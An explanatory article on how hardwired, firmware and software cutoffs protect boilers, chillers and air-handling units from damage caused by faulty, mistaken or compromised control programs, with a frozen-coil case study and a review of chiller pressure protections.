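# Hardware and firmware protections against damage caused by software: cutoffs in heating and refrigeration, and defence in depth in cyber-physical systems

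## How heating and cooling equipment is controlled, and how software can damage it

Boilers, refrigerators and air conditioners heat or cool by burning fuel or compressing gas. In most modern installations, a small computer called the controller runs them by reading sensors and switching compressors, burners, fans and valves. The machines also have simpler devices that stop them when a pressure, temperature or another quantity passes a limit. Engineers call such a device a cutoff (trade texts often write "cutout") and say that it trips when it stops the equipment. Cutoffs exist to limit the damage when the controller itself goes wrong, as controllers sometimes do.

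Heating and cooling controls are a kind of operational technology, the term that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) for programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, from pipelines to the ventilation of an office block. Automatic control is older than the computer. Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, dates the steam governor, a mechanical device that held an engine's speed steady, to 1788. Later designs put the control logic into electrical circuits, often a panel of relays, and networked computers have replaced these only in recent decades. A new program is now enough to change how a machine behaves, which with a relay panel required rewiring.

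### The control loop

A room thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. The occupant chooses a target temperature, called the setpoint, such as 20°C. A sensor measures the air temperature. The controller compares the two, and when the air is colder than the setpoint it closes a switch that starts the boiler. The room warms, the reading rises, and the controller opens the switch again. In NIST's general description, a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which works out a signal and sends it to a valve, breaker, switch or motor. Engineers call the loop closed because the result of each action comes back as the next measurement. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it runs on its settings whatever the room temperature.

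The final element is the part at the end of the control chain that physically starts or stops something, such as the fuel valve in a gas boiler. In a small refrigerator, the thermostat can switch the compressor motor directly. Larger motors draw too much current for this, and eCampusOntario's *Refrigeration System Controls* explains that the thermostat operates a contactor instead. A contactor is a heavy-duty relay in which a small current through a coil pulls together metal contacts that carry the motor's large current.

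The controller acts only on the sensor's reading. A lamp just below the thermostat will therefore keep the heating off while the house grows cold, even though every part is working as designed.

Software can also wear out equipment by switching it on and off too often. A control computer repeatedly reads its sensors, runs its program and sends out signals, in a cycle that NIST says can last from milliseconds to minutes. A thermostat that switched on and off at exactly 20°C would start and stop the boiler every few moments, so designers leave a gap between the switch-on and switch-off temperatures. *Gas Fired Boilers*, a guide from the US government laboratory PNNL, describes this "short cycling" in boilers that are too large for the house, and its adverse effects on energy use, comfort and the durability of the equipment. A program with too small a gap can cause the same problem in a boiler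 of the right size.

### From the thermostat to the building network

A large building contains many such loops, arranged in a hierarchy. *A Critical Review of Cyber-Physical Security for Building Automation Systems* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes the three levels into which the European Committee for Standardization divides building controls. The field level consists of sensors, valves and motor drives. Many of them contain a small processor with firmware, which is software stored in the device that runs its basic functions and that people rarely change, using a special update. Cardenas notes that some of these devices have no operating system and run on firmware alone. The automation level consists of equipment controllers, each serving a chiller, a boiler or an air-handling unit. Some of these are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial controllers whose program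 the owner can change. The management level consists of servers and operators' workstations, which together make up the building management system.

On a hot afternoon the building management system might lower the chilled-water setpoint from 9°C to 7°C. The chiller's controller then runs its compressors harder, and the firmware in each motor drive adjusts the motor's current many times a second. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which the upper level chooses setpoints and the lower levels handle the fast regulation. Boilers have a common version of it. ASHRAE's *Boilers*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and refrigerating engineers, describes reset controls, which change the boiler's temperature setting with the weather outside so that the water is no hotter than the building needs.

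People also reach these systems from outside the building. Li and colleagues report that some subsystems connect directly to the internet so that vendors can support them remotely, and that vendors, clients and field engineers often share passwords for the management software. The underlying networks date from when building controls had no outside connections. Li and colleagues find that all four dominant communication protocols lack strong authentication and encryption, so a controller may be unable to check who sent a new setpoint.

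AI is being added to the same hierarchy. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partners in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. The document places predictive machine-learning models mostly among the field devices, controllers and supervisory systems, and large language models mostly in the business networks above them. A command from any of these levels takes effect through the same contactor or gas valve at the bottom.

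### The refrigeration cycle and the gas boiler

Refrigeration works by boiling a liquid in one place and condensing it in another. ASHRAE's *Refrigeration Equipment* lists the basic components as a compressor, a condenser, an expansion device and an evaporator. In the evaporator, which may be a coil in a cold room or a vessel with water flowing through it, liquid refrigerant boils at low pressure and takes in heat. The compressor draws off the vapour and raises its pressure and temperature, as ASHRAE's *Liquid-Chilling Systems* describes. ACHR News' *Compressor overheating is one of the most serious field problems* explains that the gas must be hotter than its surroundings to give up heat to them. In the condenser, a fan or a flow of water carries the heat away and the gas turns back into liquid. The expansion valve then passes the liquid through a narrow opening into the low-pressure side,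 where it cools sharply and boils again. While the compressor runs, one side of the circuit is at high pressure and the other at low pressure, and both pressures depend on how fast heat enters at the evaporator and leaves at the condenser.

A gas boiler burns gas in a combustion chamber and passes the heat through metal walls to water, which a pump sends round the radiators. Explain that Stuff's *Gas central heating boilers* explains that the boiler has to keep firing because the water comes back cooler. In ASHRAE's ignition sequence, air first flushes any unspent fuel from the chamber. A pilot flame lights, the main gas follows, and an infrared or ultraviolet scanner checks for a proper flame. If it finds none, the flame monitor cuts off the fuel and air flushes the chamber again. The boiler is also a pressure vessel with a rated maximum. The American limits for low-pressure hot-water boilers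 are 160 pounds per square inch and 250°F (about 11 bar and 121°C), and ASHRAE relies on controls and relief valves to keep the boiler within them.

### The hazards and the quantities that signal them

Each of the main hazards shows itself in something that a fairly simple instrument can measure.

| Hazard | How it comes about | Quantity that signals it | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High pressure in the refrigeration circuit | The condenser cannot shed heat while the compressor keeps pumping | Pressure at the compressor's outlet (discharge pressure) | Leak or rupture; overloaded compressor |
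| Low pressure in the refrigeration circuit | Refrigerant has leaked out, or too little heat reaches the evaporator | Pressure at the compressor's inlet (suction pressure) | Compressor short of the cold gas that cools it |
| Overheated motor | Overload, a jammed rotor or too many starts | Motor current; temperature of the windings | Burnt insulation |
| Frozen coil or chiller | Too little air or water passes over the evaporator | Suction pressure; temperature of the coil or water | Blocked airflow; split water tubes |
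| Overheated boiler | The burner fires without enough water flow, or does not stop | Water temperature; pressure | Steam, excess pressure, failed joints |
| Dry boiler | Water leaks away or the feed stops | Water level | Cracked cast iron; deformed steel tubes |
| Unburnt gas | The fuel valve is open and there is no flame | Light from the flame; flow of combustion air | Explosion |

Makers and users of very different machines guard against nearly the same conditions. *Aviation Support Equipment Technician*, a US Navy training manual, describes compressor switches that protect against high discharge pressure and low suction pressure. Trane's *Compressor Protection CGAF*, a support page for one of the company's chillers, adds excess current and winding temperature. Copeland's *HVAC and Refrigeration Pressure & Temperature Controls* includes loss of refrigerant and freezing. For large boilers,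 Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Control of power boilers* calls for a shutdown on low water, loss of flame, loss of combustion air, abnormal fuel pressure and high temperature or steam pressure, whether the main control is in automatic or manual mode.

A pressure reading shows the condition but usually not its cause. Suction pressure falls when refrigerant has escaped, but also when a clogged filter reduces the flow of warm air to the evaporator. As eCampusOntario notes, suction pressure changes along with the temperature of the refrigerant coming from the evaporator, so a low reading can also warn of frost. This ambiguity matters little for stopping a compressor, since it should stop in either case.

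Software can cause most of these conditions with ordinary commands. Running the compressor is dangerous if the condenser fan stays off for long, and so is firing the burner without the pump running. A controller that checks each command by itself won't detect these dangers, because they come from the combination of commands or from how long it lasts.

Older burners did much of this coordination in hardware. ASHRAE describes designs in which a single actuator moved the air damper and the fuel valves through a common linkage, so that air and fuel rose and fell together. The linkage was cumbersome to tune, and the adjustment was easily lost when a set screw worked loose. Newer burners have separate actuators for the damper and each fuel valve, and a microprocessor coordinates them. These burners use fuel more efficiently over the whole range of output, but their ratio of gas to air depends on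 the program being correct.

### Fault, mistake and compromise

A controller may give a harmful command because a component has failed. NIST, which calls such failures structural, lists processors, input and output cards, power supplies, sensors and software among the things that fail through age, exhausted resources or conditions outside their design. A mistake in the program or the configuration can have the same effect. NIST's examples of accidental threats are an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a setpoint, and an engineer who changes the live system in the belief that it is the development copy. The remaining route is compromise, in which someone who has gained access to the controller uses it to cause harm. That person need not be an outsider: NIST counts as an insider anyone with authorised access who uses it in a way that the people who granted it did not approve. (NIST has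 a fourth class, environmental, for floods, storms and failures of outside supplies. Those mostly strike the equipment without passing through the controller's commands.)

Suppose that boilers in three buildings should each hold their water at 75°C. In the first building, the sensor has drifted with age and reads 20 degrees low, so the controller heats the water to 95°C while recording 75°C. In the second, the sensor is accurate, but an installer has typed 95 instead of 75. In the third, an intruder has entered 95 deliberately. The water reaches 95°C in all three because the gas valve opens when current flows through its coil, whatever the reason for the current. The controller's records give little sign of a problem. They show a steady 75°C in the first building, and a boiler correctly holding a setpoint of 95°C in the other two.

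A person can often work out afterwards which of the three it was, by comparing the sensor with a good thermometer or looking up who changed the setting. That takes time, and a boiler or compressor may be damaged in the meantime, so the usual practice is to stop the equipment first. A refrigeration handbook from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) treats a tripped safety device as a sign of a breakdown or malfunction, and tells the operator to find and repair the cause before restarting.

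There is little record of attacks breaking heating or cooling machinery in buildings. Li and colleagues describe six incidents between 2013 and 2021. In one, a flood of network traffic shut down two apartment heating systems in Finland in October 2016. In another, a firm in Germany lost contact with three-quarters of the devices in an office building in 2021 and had to work the lights from the central circuit breakers. In a third, attackers used network credentials stolen from a supplier of refrigeration and heating equipment to attack the retailer Target's network. Li and colleagues mention no burst circuit or ruined compressor in any of the six, and the general consequences they list for such attacks are discomfort, wasted energy and unexpected downtime. The evidence that software can wreck this equipment comes more from the physics in the table and from long experience with faults and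 mistakes than from past attacks on buildings.

That experience made redundancy the standard remedy. Fire Engineering's *Construction Concerns* says that over the last hundred years it has proved the key to running automatic boilers unattended, with a second control to shut the boiler down if the first fails. In the example above, a separate switch with its own sensor and a limit of 90°C would stop the burner in all three buildings, whatever had made the water too hot, provided the original fault had not also affected the switch. A drifting sensor cannot affect the switch unless the two devices share that sensor. The installer's mistake might affect both devices if the same person entered both limits at the same keyboard, and the intruder might change both limits if the second is also set in software.

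## Software, firmware and hardwired protections

The 90°C limit for the three boilers could be a line in the controller's program, a routine in the firmware of a separate device, or a mechanical switch in the wiring of the gas valve. Each version would stop the burner at the same temperature, and they might look alike on a drawing. They differ in what has to be working when the water reaches 90°C, who can change the limit, and how that person would get access to it.

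In a software protection, the controller's program reads a condition and acts on it. A firmware protection does the same with code built into a device. A hardwired protection consists of switches, relays and wires, and acts without any program. Many protections are interlocks. In *Software vs. Hardwired Interlocks*, Ryan (2025), a commissioning engineer, defines an interlock as a dependency between two processes in which the second cannot run unless the first is in a certain state. In one of his examples, steam heats water in a heat exchanger, and the steam valve stays closed unless water is flowing. An engineer can build that interlock from a flow switch and a relay or write it in code, and the valve behaves the same way in normal operation.

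| | Software | Firmware | Hardwired |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must work | Sensor, controller, correct program, output relay, final element | Sensor, the device's own processor and code, output, final element | Switch, wires, relay or contactor |
| Who can change it | Anyone with programming rights; often operators too | The maker, or someone who can load an update; technicians can often change the settings | Someone standing at the machine with tools |
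| By what route | Keyboard, building network, remote connection | Network update, service port or flash drive; on some devices only a new chip | Adjusting screw, jumper wire, replacement part |

Hardwired devices vary in how easily someone on site can alter them. Johnson Controls' *P100 Series Encapsulated Pressure Controls* (2014) describes pressure switches whose limits are calibrated at the factory and can't be adjusted afterwards, so changing the limit means fitting another switch. Bypassing a safety switch requires a person in the plant room, but that person needs only a short piece of wire to join the switch's two terminals, and the circuit then behaves as though the switch never opened. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, asks in its guidance for permanent, controlled means of bypassing a protection instead of such jumper leads.

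### One pressure switch in two circuits

A compressor's high-pressure switch is a pair of contacts on the discharge side that open when the pressure exceeds a limit. York, a brand of the equipment maker Johnson Controls, says the switch guards against high pressure caused by a blocked condenser coil or a failed condenser motor. The switch itself contains no program, but where its two wires connect determines whether the protection depends on one.

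Trane's instructions for its Symbio controllers put the switch in series between the controller's compressor output and the coil of the contactor, so current must pass through the switch to reach the coil. Suppose the condenser fan fails on a hot day while the controller's program is stuck with the compressor output on. The pressure rises and the switch opens. The coil loses its current, the contactor's contacts spring apart and the compressor stops, even though the program still has the output on.

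When its program is working, the Symbio controller adds to the hardwired protection. If it senses no current while it is calling for cooling, it holds the compressor off. If the circuit opens four times in a row during one call for cooling, the controller locks the compressor out until someone resets it by hand.

In the other circuit, described in Johnson Controls' *Smart Equipment Controls Sequence of Operation Technical Bulletin* (2024), the switch is an input to the control board. According to a Johnson Controls installation manual, the board sends 24 volts through the switch and checks that the voltage returns. The program reads this input only while it has the compressor relay turned on. If the switch stays open for more than two cycles of the mains supply, about a thirtieth of a second in North America, the program turns the relay off and waits before trying again. Three openings within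 two hours of running time cause a lockout and an alarm on the display.

While the program is running properly, the second circuit is as good as the first for most purposes, and a response time of a thirtieth of a second is short enough because the pressure builds up more slowly. If the program gets stuck, the switch still opens when the pressure rises and removes the voltage from the input terminal, but the program no longer reads that terminal, so the relay stays on and the compressor keeps pumping. The board may have other defences against a stuck program, but the pressure switch alone cannot stop the compressor.

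Even the series circuit relies partly on software, because the program counts to four. The counting rule implies that the switch closes again by itself once the pressure has fallen. A stuck program would then restart the compressor each time, and the machine would cycle between the limit and a lower pressure until someone noticed. The pressure would stay within bounds, but the motor and contactor would wear out. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises in its guidance for hazardous plants that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification. A switch with a reset button on its body meets that advice without any software.

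A software lockout is also easier to undo remotely. On the Johnson Controls board, the lockout clears when the call for cooling ends, and a user can clear it earlier by changing ResetLO from "no" to "yes" in the user interface. This means an engineer doesn't have to visit the site after a harmless trip, but a faulty or compromised command can also trigger another attempt to start the compressor.

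Many machines now combine a network connection with physical protective switches. A wiring diagram from Trane (2023) lists a Symbio controller, a Wi-Fi antenna and two high-pressure cutouts. If the cutouts are wired in series, as the Symbio instructions describe, an intruder who reached the controller over Wi-Fi could command the compressor to run but could not make current flow through an open cutout.

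### Why the circuit needs power to run

In the series circuit, the compressor runs only as long as current holds the contactor closed. Engineers call this "de-energize to trip", and Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* lists safer behaviour during power loss and fewer dangerous failure modes among its advantages. A broken wire, a loose terminal or a blown fuse interrupts the current just as the pressure switch does. The compressor then stops and the cold room warms, which prompts someone to investigate.

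In the opposite design, the switch circuit carries no current during normal operation. When the pressure is too high, the switch closes and current flows to a relay that stops the machine. If a wire in that circuit breaks, the compressor keeps running normally for months or years, and the owner discovers the break when the pressure gets too high and the relay doesn't respond.

Hardwired circuits are not always designed to fail safe. Ryan's example of a hardwired interlock is a pressure switch in an air duct that closes a contact, energising a relay that cuts power to the fans. Taken literally, this design would leave the fans running unprotected if the wire between the switch and the relay broke, and nobody could see the fault. The circuit would still score well on the test in the table, since it has no program to fail and nobody can alter it remotely.

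For this reason ONR sorts faults in a protection by whether they stop it from acting and whether anyone learns of them when they occur. It regards dangerous faults that stay hidden as the greatest threat, because only a deliberate test will find them. A broken wire poses the least threat in a circuit that trips the protection when it loses power, because the fault reveals itself. ONR gives the example of sensors that send their reading as an electric current. Designers give these a "live zero", which means that the sensor still sends a small current at the bottom of its range. A complete loss of current can then only mean a fault, and the protection trips.

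No circuit can make every fault safe. ONR calls that very difficult and settles for making the most likely failures safe, along with the loss of power and other supplies. Arcing can weld a contactor's contacts together, so that the motor keeps running even when the coil is de-energised. A stray strand of wire across the switch bypasses it, as a jumper would. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a standard from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) in the US, covers the loss of electricity, air supply or control signal but expressly excludes internal failures of the instruments.

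A design can also be safe against one hazard but unsafe against another. ONR gives the example of a seat belt buckle that tends to fail closed, which holds the passenger in a collision but traps them in a fire. Some protective actions, such as starting a pump or opening a powered valve, need energy. HSE points out that the supplies they depend on are part of the protection and have to be equally reliable.

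ONR warns that if a circuit causes too many false trips because of loose terminals, operators come under pressure to restart the plant before they have dealt with the fault, and they stop believing that a trip indicates a real problem.

### The frozen coil

Ryan's firm was called in when a building owner and a controls contractor disagreed about who was responsible for a burst cooling coil. The building's old control system had stopped working, and nobody could recover its program or setpoints, so the contractor wrote a new program from the original drawings. The contractor also installed new controllers but kept the existing sensors, fans, dampers and wiring. During the first cold snap of the winter, a coil in one air-handling unit froze and burst, causing nearly $20,000 of damage.

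An air-handling unit blows air over coils carrying hot or chilled water and into the building's ducts. This one had a supply fan for the building and a smaller intake fan in the outdoor-air duct. A damper, a motorised flap between the intake and the coil, controlled whether outdoor air could enter. A freeze thermostat protected the coil.

Trane's *Low Temperature Cutout Control* (2020) describes how such a device works. A thin tube about 6 metres long, filled with vapour, runs back and forth across the coil. As the tube cools, the pressure of the vapour changes, and at a set temperature it moves an electrical switch. Many such devices are factory-set and sealed at 35°F (just under 2°C). The switch responds to the coldest stretch of about 40 centimetres, so it can detect one freezing corner even when the air over most of the coil is warm. Trane tells installers to run the tube within 6 inches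 (15 cm) of the bottom of the coil, where the coldest air collects.

The drawings contained three interlocks, and Ryan worked out from the wiring diagram which of them existed as wires.

| Interlock | Form | During the cold snap |
|---|---|---|
| The supply fan stops if the freeze thermostat trips | Hardwired | Worked, and the supply fan stopped |
| The damper opens only if the supply fan is running | Software | Absent from the new program, so the damper stayed open |
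| The intake fan runs only if the damper is open | Hardwired | Worked, and the intake fan kept running |

The designer had meant the thermostat to stop the supply fan, the controller to detect this and close the damper, and the closed damper to stop the intake fan. The controller had no separate command for the intake fan, so only this sequence could stop it. But the controller did not close the damper when the supply fan stopped. It held the damper open because its schedule showed the building as occupied, and the intake fan kept blowing freezing air over the coil until the coil burst.

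The thermostat had detected the cold and stopped the supply fan through its hardwired connection. Stopping the fan did not put the coil in a safe state, which for this hazard required shutting out outdoor air. The third interlock also worked as wired. It permitted operation when the damper was open, but the program controlled the damper's position. A hardwired interlock whose condition is set by software offers no more protection than that software.

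The contractor had assumed that the second interlock was hardwired, or at least that the thermostat would cut the power to the intake fan. Ryan agrees that such wiring would have been appropriate, but the drawings showed none, and he identifies the missing program as the root cause. That seems right as a judgement on the contract, but the original design was also partly at fault because it made the coil's protection depend on one line of code between two good pieces of wiring. The repair added the missing interlock to the contractor's program and extra hardwired interlocks between the fans.

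A test on a mild day could have revealed the gap if the tester had checked more than the first fan. Under Trane's checkout procedure, the installer operates the thermostat's contacts by hand to confirm the electrical connections. In Ryan's building, this would have stopped the supply fan as expected, and the installer could have left without checking the damper.

A US military guide specification hosted by the Whole Building Design Guide (WBDG) has the freeze thermostat wired directly to the supply fan's starter, so it can stop the fan even when the fan's switch is set to HAND, for continuous running. The controller must also monitor the thermostat and the fan's status. If the thermostat trips or the fan stops, the controller disables all its control loops, which closes the outdoor-air dampers. After a freeze trip, someone must reset the thermostat and then the controller. The direct wiring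 stops only the fan, so closing the dampers still depends on the program, as in Ryan's case, but the specification explicitly requires the step that the contractor there left out.

Software can also worsen the damage after a frozen coil cracks. Trane notes that the control system may sense the lower water pressure and increase the flow to compensate.

### What software does better

Ryan regards hardwired interlocks as more reliable and easier to troubleshoot than software interlocks, but he doesn't conclude that designers should hardwire everything. Hardwired interlocks generally cost more and can handle only binary conditions, such as open or closed and running or stopped. A software interlock costs little once the sensors are connected, and the owner can revise it when the building changes.

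Many useful conditions are not binary. One of Kutztown University's programs for its air-handling units prepares to leave mechanical cooling if the outdoor temperature is more than two degrees below a heating setpoint, or if the supply air is colder than the midpoint between the heating and cooling targets while the cooling valve is closed. It leaves only after a timer reaches ten, and goes back to cooling if the conditions recover before then. To do this with relays, an electrician would need several thermostats and a timer, and would have to readjust them whenever someone changed a target. The same collection of programs makes the fan's start depend on the freeze thermostat and the smoke detector, which are binary and would be easy to wire.

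Low pressure in a refrigeration circuit also suits a program, which can account for time and circumstances in ways a plain switch cannot. Starting a compressor can briefly pull down the suction pressure, so a plain switch in series might stop a healthy machine at every start. The Johnson Controls board ignores its low-pressure switch for the first 30 seconds of running. Trane's controller waits until its low-pressure switch has been open for one continuous second, then turns the compressor off for at least three minutes. On York's boards, a freeze trip in cold weather still stops the compressor but does not lead to a lockout.

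Software can also record faults. The Johnson Controls board logs the first high-pressure trip and tracks the running time after it, so a mechanic can learn that the condenser is working poorly before the compressor locks out. ONR also thinks inherently complicated tasks are probably simpler to carry out in software than in wiring, because engineers have better-established methods for developing complex programs than complex circuits.

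It makes sense to hardwire the few limits beyond which equipment breaks, and to let programs handle timing, records and the gentler responses that come before those limits. In Trane's high-pressure circuit, one switch stops the compressor directly, while the controller monitors and counts the stops.

### Protections in firmware

Firmware falls between software and hardwired protections because the result of the test varies so much from device to device. The Johnson Controls board is a controller, but its code is firmware in the ordinary sense because it is stored on the board and a technician updates it with a flash drive. Other devices hold a few hundred lines of code that nobody changes after the device leaves the factory.

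The most common example in cooling equipment is the minimum-off timer, which keeps a compressor from restarting too soon after it stops. It protects against rapid switching, whether the cause is a bad thermostat, a badly chosen setpoint or a building management system under someone else's control. Requests from all of these go through the board, which delays them until the timer runs out. On the Johnson Controls board, a button marked CANCEL sets a running timer to zero. The button shortens a technician's wait, but anyone standing at the unit can press it.

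A timer can even be built into the compressor contactor, below the controller. Emerson sells a contactor with its own microprocessor, which provides short-cycle protection and guards against low supply voltage. If the controller switches its output on and off erratically, the contactor still spaces out the compressor's starts. It also controls the switching to reduce arcing, which makes the contacts less likely to weld.

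The same product shows how firmware can enter a circuit that looks hardwired. Emerson's specification lists a latching relay, which stays in its last position without current. In an ordinary contactor, a spring pushes the contacts apart when a pressure switch interrupts the coil current. In a latching relay, the contacts have to be driven open, presumably by the microprocessor. The unit fits the same mounting holes as a mechanical contactor, so a technician could swap one for the other without changing the wiring. The drawing would look much the same, but the pressure cutoff would now depend on the contactor's firmware as well.

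Motor drives have a comparable protection. A drive's firmware measures the current to the motor and holds it below a limit, whatever speed the controller commands. The code that does this rarely changes, but the limit is usually a setting, and on many drives a technician can change it from a keypad or over the network. The test therefore has to cover the stored values as well as the code, because a wrong setting can weaken the protection even when the code is unchanged.

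A watchdog timer, usually a hardware counter, guards against a frozen program. It resets the processor or switches off its outputs unless the program restarts the count at regular intervals. In the Johnson Controls circuit with the stuck program, a watchdog that switches off outputs would turn off the compressor relay even though the program had ignored the pressure switch. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work from the International Labour Organization, describes a wider version in which a machine's self-checks trigger a secondary switch-off, but notes that even this is not completely fail-safe.

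A faulty program can still restart its watchdog on time. In Ryan's building, the controller was running normally with one line missing from its program, so no watchdog would have reacted. A program that someone has altered can also keep restarting its watchdog.

Signed updates are one of two further measures that protect the firmware itself. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature for each new version, and the device checks the signature before installing anything. Someone without the key cannot produce a file that the device will accept. The check does not detect errors in the maker's own code, and it does not protect the device if someone steals the key or if the checking routine has a flaw. Without an effective check, attackers can install an update that wrecks the device, as they did when they destroyed firmware at Polish energy sites.

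A physical write-protect switch blocks changes until someone moves it by hand. The best kind disconnects the signal that the memory chip needs to accept new data. In a weaker kind, the firmware reads the switch's position and refuses updates when the switch is set to protect, so the switch is just another input to a program, like the pressure switch in the second circuit.

### The IEC 60730 classes

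Regulators and test laboratories have had to decide how much checking such code needs. Their main reference for heating, cooling and household appliances is IEC 60730, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for automatic controls. *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), from the testing company Intertek, explains that laboratories used to test thermostats and relays by operating them thousands of times and checking for drift, which revealed little about a microcontroller. Annex H of the standard covers electronic controls and sorts their functions into three classes.

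| Class | In Intertek's account | In Microchip's account |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody relies on it for safety | Not intended to be relied on for the safety of the equipment |
| B | Prevents fire, shock or injury; must tolerate a single fault | Prevents hazards if a fault other than a software fault occurs |
| C | Prevents special hazards such as explosion; must tolerate a second fault as well | Prevents hazards without the use of other protective devices |

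A room thermostat that only keeps people comfortable would be in class A. A limit control that keeps a heater from starting a fire would be in class B. Firmware that checks for a flame and closes the gas valve would be in class C, since unburnt gas can explode. Class C generally calls for two channels that each perform the protective function, or one reliable channel with an independent monitor.

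*Software Classes*, from the microcontroller maker Microchip, puts most household appliances in class B. It classifies code by what other protection remains if the code fails, whereas Intertek's wording classifies it by how severe the harm could be. If a water heater's only protection against starting a fire is a temperature limit in firmware, that firmware is class B under Intertek's wording, because the hazard is fire, but looks like class C under Microchip's, because no other device would act if the code failed. Microchip's wording therefore gives designers a practical reason to keep a cheap mechanical limit alongside the firmware one.

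For classes B and C, the laboratory analyses possible component failures, inserts faults to check the analysis, and tests the safety functions before and after exposing the product to electromagnetic interference. It also reviews how the maker wrote, tested and versioned the firmware. These checks do not prove the code correct. The laboratory can test the effect of a failed transistor directly, but for programming mistakes it relies largely on the quality of the development process.

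The examination also applies to the version of the code that the laboratory saw, so an update can undo part of what the certificate was based on. Intertek lists control of firmware versions among the duties that continue after certification, along with production-line tests and follow-up inspections. The standard has begun to take remote connections into account. The burner-control part of IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* includes "smart enabled controls" in its scope, with remote control of burner operations as an example, and the contents of IEC (2026) list definitions for access to data exchange.

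### When firmware deserves the trust given to wiring

ONR's guidance distinguishes a system's dependability, which is how far people could safely rely on it, from their dependence on it, which is how far they actually do. Dependability must exceed dependence, by a margin that grows with the uncertainty. Simple wiring needs a smaller margin because engineers have good figures for how long switches and relays last, and because a periodic test can cover nearly everything a simple circuit does. Complex software needs a larger margin because its faults are mistakes that were present from the start, so no wear-out curve describes them, and a periodic test will miss them unless it happens to use the combination of inputs that triggers them.

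On that reasoning, ONR would normally assume that complex technology might fail on about three demands in ten unless the operator can justify a better figure. But it does not exclude microprocessors. Its example is a temperature trip whose program reads an input, compares it with a stored limit and sets an output, which ONR considers simple enough to understand. Few people can explain in detail how a microprocessor works or how a wire conducts electricity. People trust wires because of long experience with them, and a long enough record can justify similar confidence in a microprocessor, though ONR still considers wires more trustworthy.

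This argument depends on two conditions that are easy to overlook. First, the record must belong to the same chip, and makers often change a chip's internal construction without changing its function. Second, the program must stay small. Designers are tempted to put several trips into one processor, where a single fault can disable all of them. ONR also wants any self-testing code kept subordinate, so that a fault in it can never prevent the trip.

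The ISO 13577 series for industrial heating equipment reflects a similar view. It allows a wired protective system made entirely of devices that meet their own product standards, and does not apply the general functional-safety standards to that system. In effect, it treats a certified device with a fixed function as a component, much like a relay, even though some of these devices may well contain firmware.

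Firmware can deserve as much trust as wiring if it does one simple job, has a good service record, does not depend on the controller it guards against, and stays unchanged. Wiring meets the last condition by default, but whether firmware meets it depends on how it can be updated.

Two versions of the 90°C limit run identical code, and each has its own sensor, processor and relay in the gas valve's circuit. Nobody can change the code or the temperature setting of the fixed version after manufacture, but the networked version accepts changes to both over the building network.

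The fixed and networked limits both stop the burner in the buildings with the drifting sensor and the mistyped setpoint, unless the installer also mistyped the value in the networked limit. In the building with the intruder, the fixed limit stops the burner, but the networked limit does so only if it is out of the intruder's reach or if its passwords and signature check keep the intruder out. It therefore depends on the same kind of defence that has already failed at the controller. Some industrial safety controllers that engineers can reprogram over a network share this weakness.

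An update can cause harm without any intruder. The US Department of Defense (DoD) describes an incident at a NASA research facility in which a security patch stopped the monitoring equipment of a large engineering oven. A fire then destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. If the patch was genuine, as security patches normally are, a signature check would have accepted it. A faulty update could disable the networked limit in every building that received it, while the fixed limit would keep working.

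The networked version makes firmware easier to repair. If the maker finds a mistake in the code, it can correct thousands of networked devices in a day, while an owner of the fixed version has to replace the part or accept the mistake. This matters more for larger programs. A routine that compares one temperature with one number has few places for a mistake, and the maker can test it thoroughly before it leaves the factory. A burner controller that times the air purge, lights the pilot and interprets a flame signal has many more, and an owner may reasonably want a way to correct it.

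For code of that kind, a write-protect switch that physically disconnects the memory is a good compromise. The device behaves like the fixed version until someone visits it, moves the switch and loads the update. The visits cost money, and a technician may forget to move the switch back. Some owners have accepted the loss of convenience for whole systems. The minimum requirements in DoD's *Cybersecurity of Facility-Related Control Systems (FRCS)* (2023), design criteria that the department has since cancelled, included reducing dependence on the network and providing no remote access.

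## The cutoffs on a refrigeration circuit and on a boiler

A large chiller has several protections against high pressure, each acting at a different pressure. The mild responses come first because they cause the owner little trouble. A relief valve comes last and protects the vessel by releasing refrigerant. Boilers follow a similar plan, with protections that monitor water temperature, water level and flame.

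### A condenser that cannot shed heat

Johnson Controls' *Air-Cooled Screw Liquid Chillers* (2015) is the manual for a York machine that chills water for large buildings. The machine has two compressors, each with its own circuit of R-134a refrigerant, and a variable-speed drive controls the motors' speed. All the pressures in the table below come from this manual, because limits depend on the refrigerant. For example, Daikin Applied's *Trailblazer AGZ-F Air-Cooled Scroll Chillers* (2026) gives a software cutoff of 610 psi for a chiller filled with R-32, nearly twice the York machine's.

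If the condenser fans on one circuit stop while its compressor keeps running, the compressor goes on pushing hot gas into a condenser that can no longer turn it into liquid fast enough, and the pressure rises. Blocked airflow has much the same effect. Eamonn Ryan, a trade writer, reports a discussion in which John Broughton recalled dumpsters and even hedges blocking the airflow.

| Discharge pressure | What acts | What it senses | What it stops | What it costs |
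|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 325 psi | Unloading by the controller | Electronic pressure sensor | Nothing, but the compressor slows | Some cooling |
| Above 325 psi (22.4 bar) for half a second | Software cutoff | Electronic pressure sensor | The compressor, by slowing it to a halt | All cooling from that circuit, at least until the pressure falls to 295 psi |
| 337 psi (23.2 bar), give or take 8 psi | High-pressure switch | Its own pressure element | The compressor, at once | An abrupt stop, and a wait until the pressure falls to about 252 psi |
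| Higher still | Relief valve | The pressure itself, against a spring | Nothing, but refrigerant escapes | The refrigerant, and a repair |

Normally, the controller keeps the pressure down by starting more fans or speeding them up. When that is not enough, it unloads the compressor so that it pumps less gas. York gives the example of a water-cooled chiller with a dirty cooling tower. Unloading lets the chiller run at reduced capacity until someone cleans the tower. Otherwise, the pressure would rise to the cutoff and the building would lose all its cooling. If the fans have stopped, even a slow compressor may deliver more heat than the condenser can lose.

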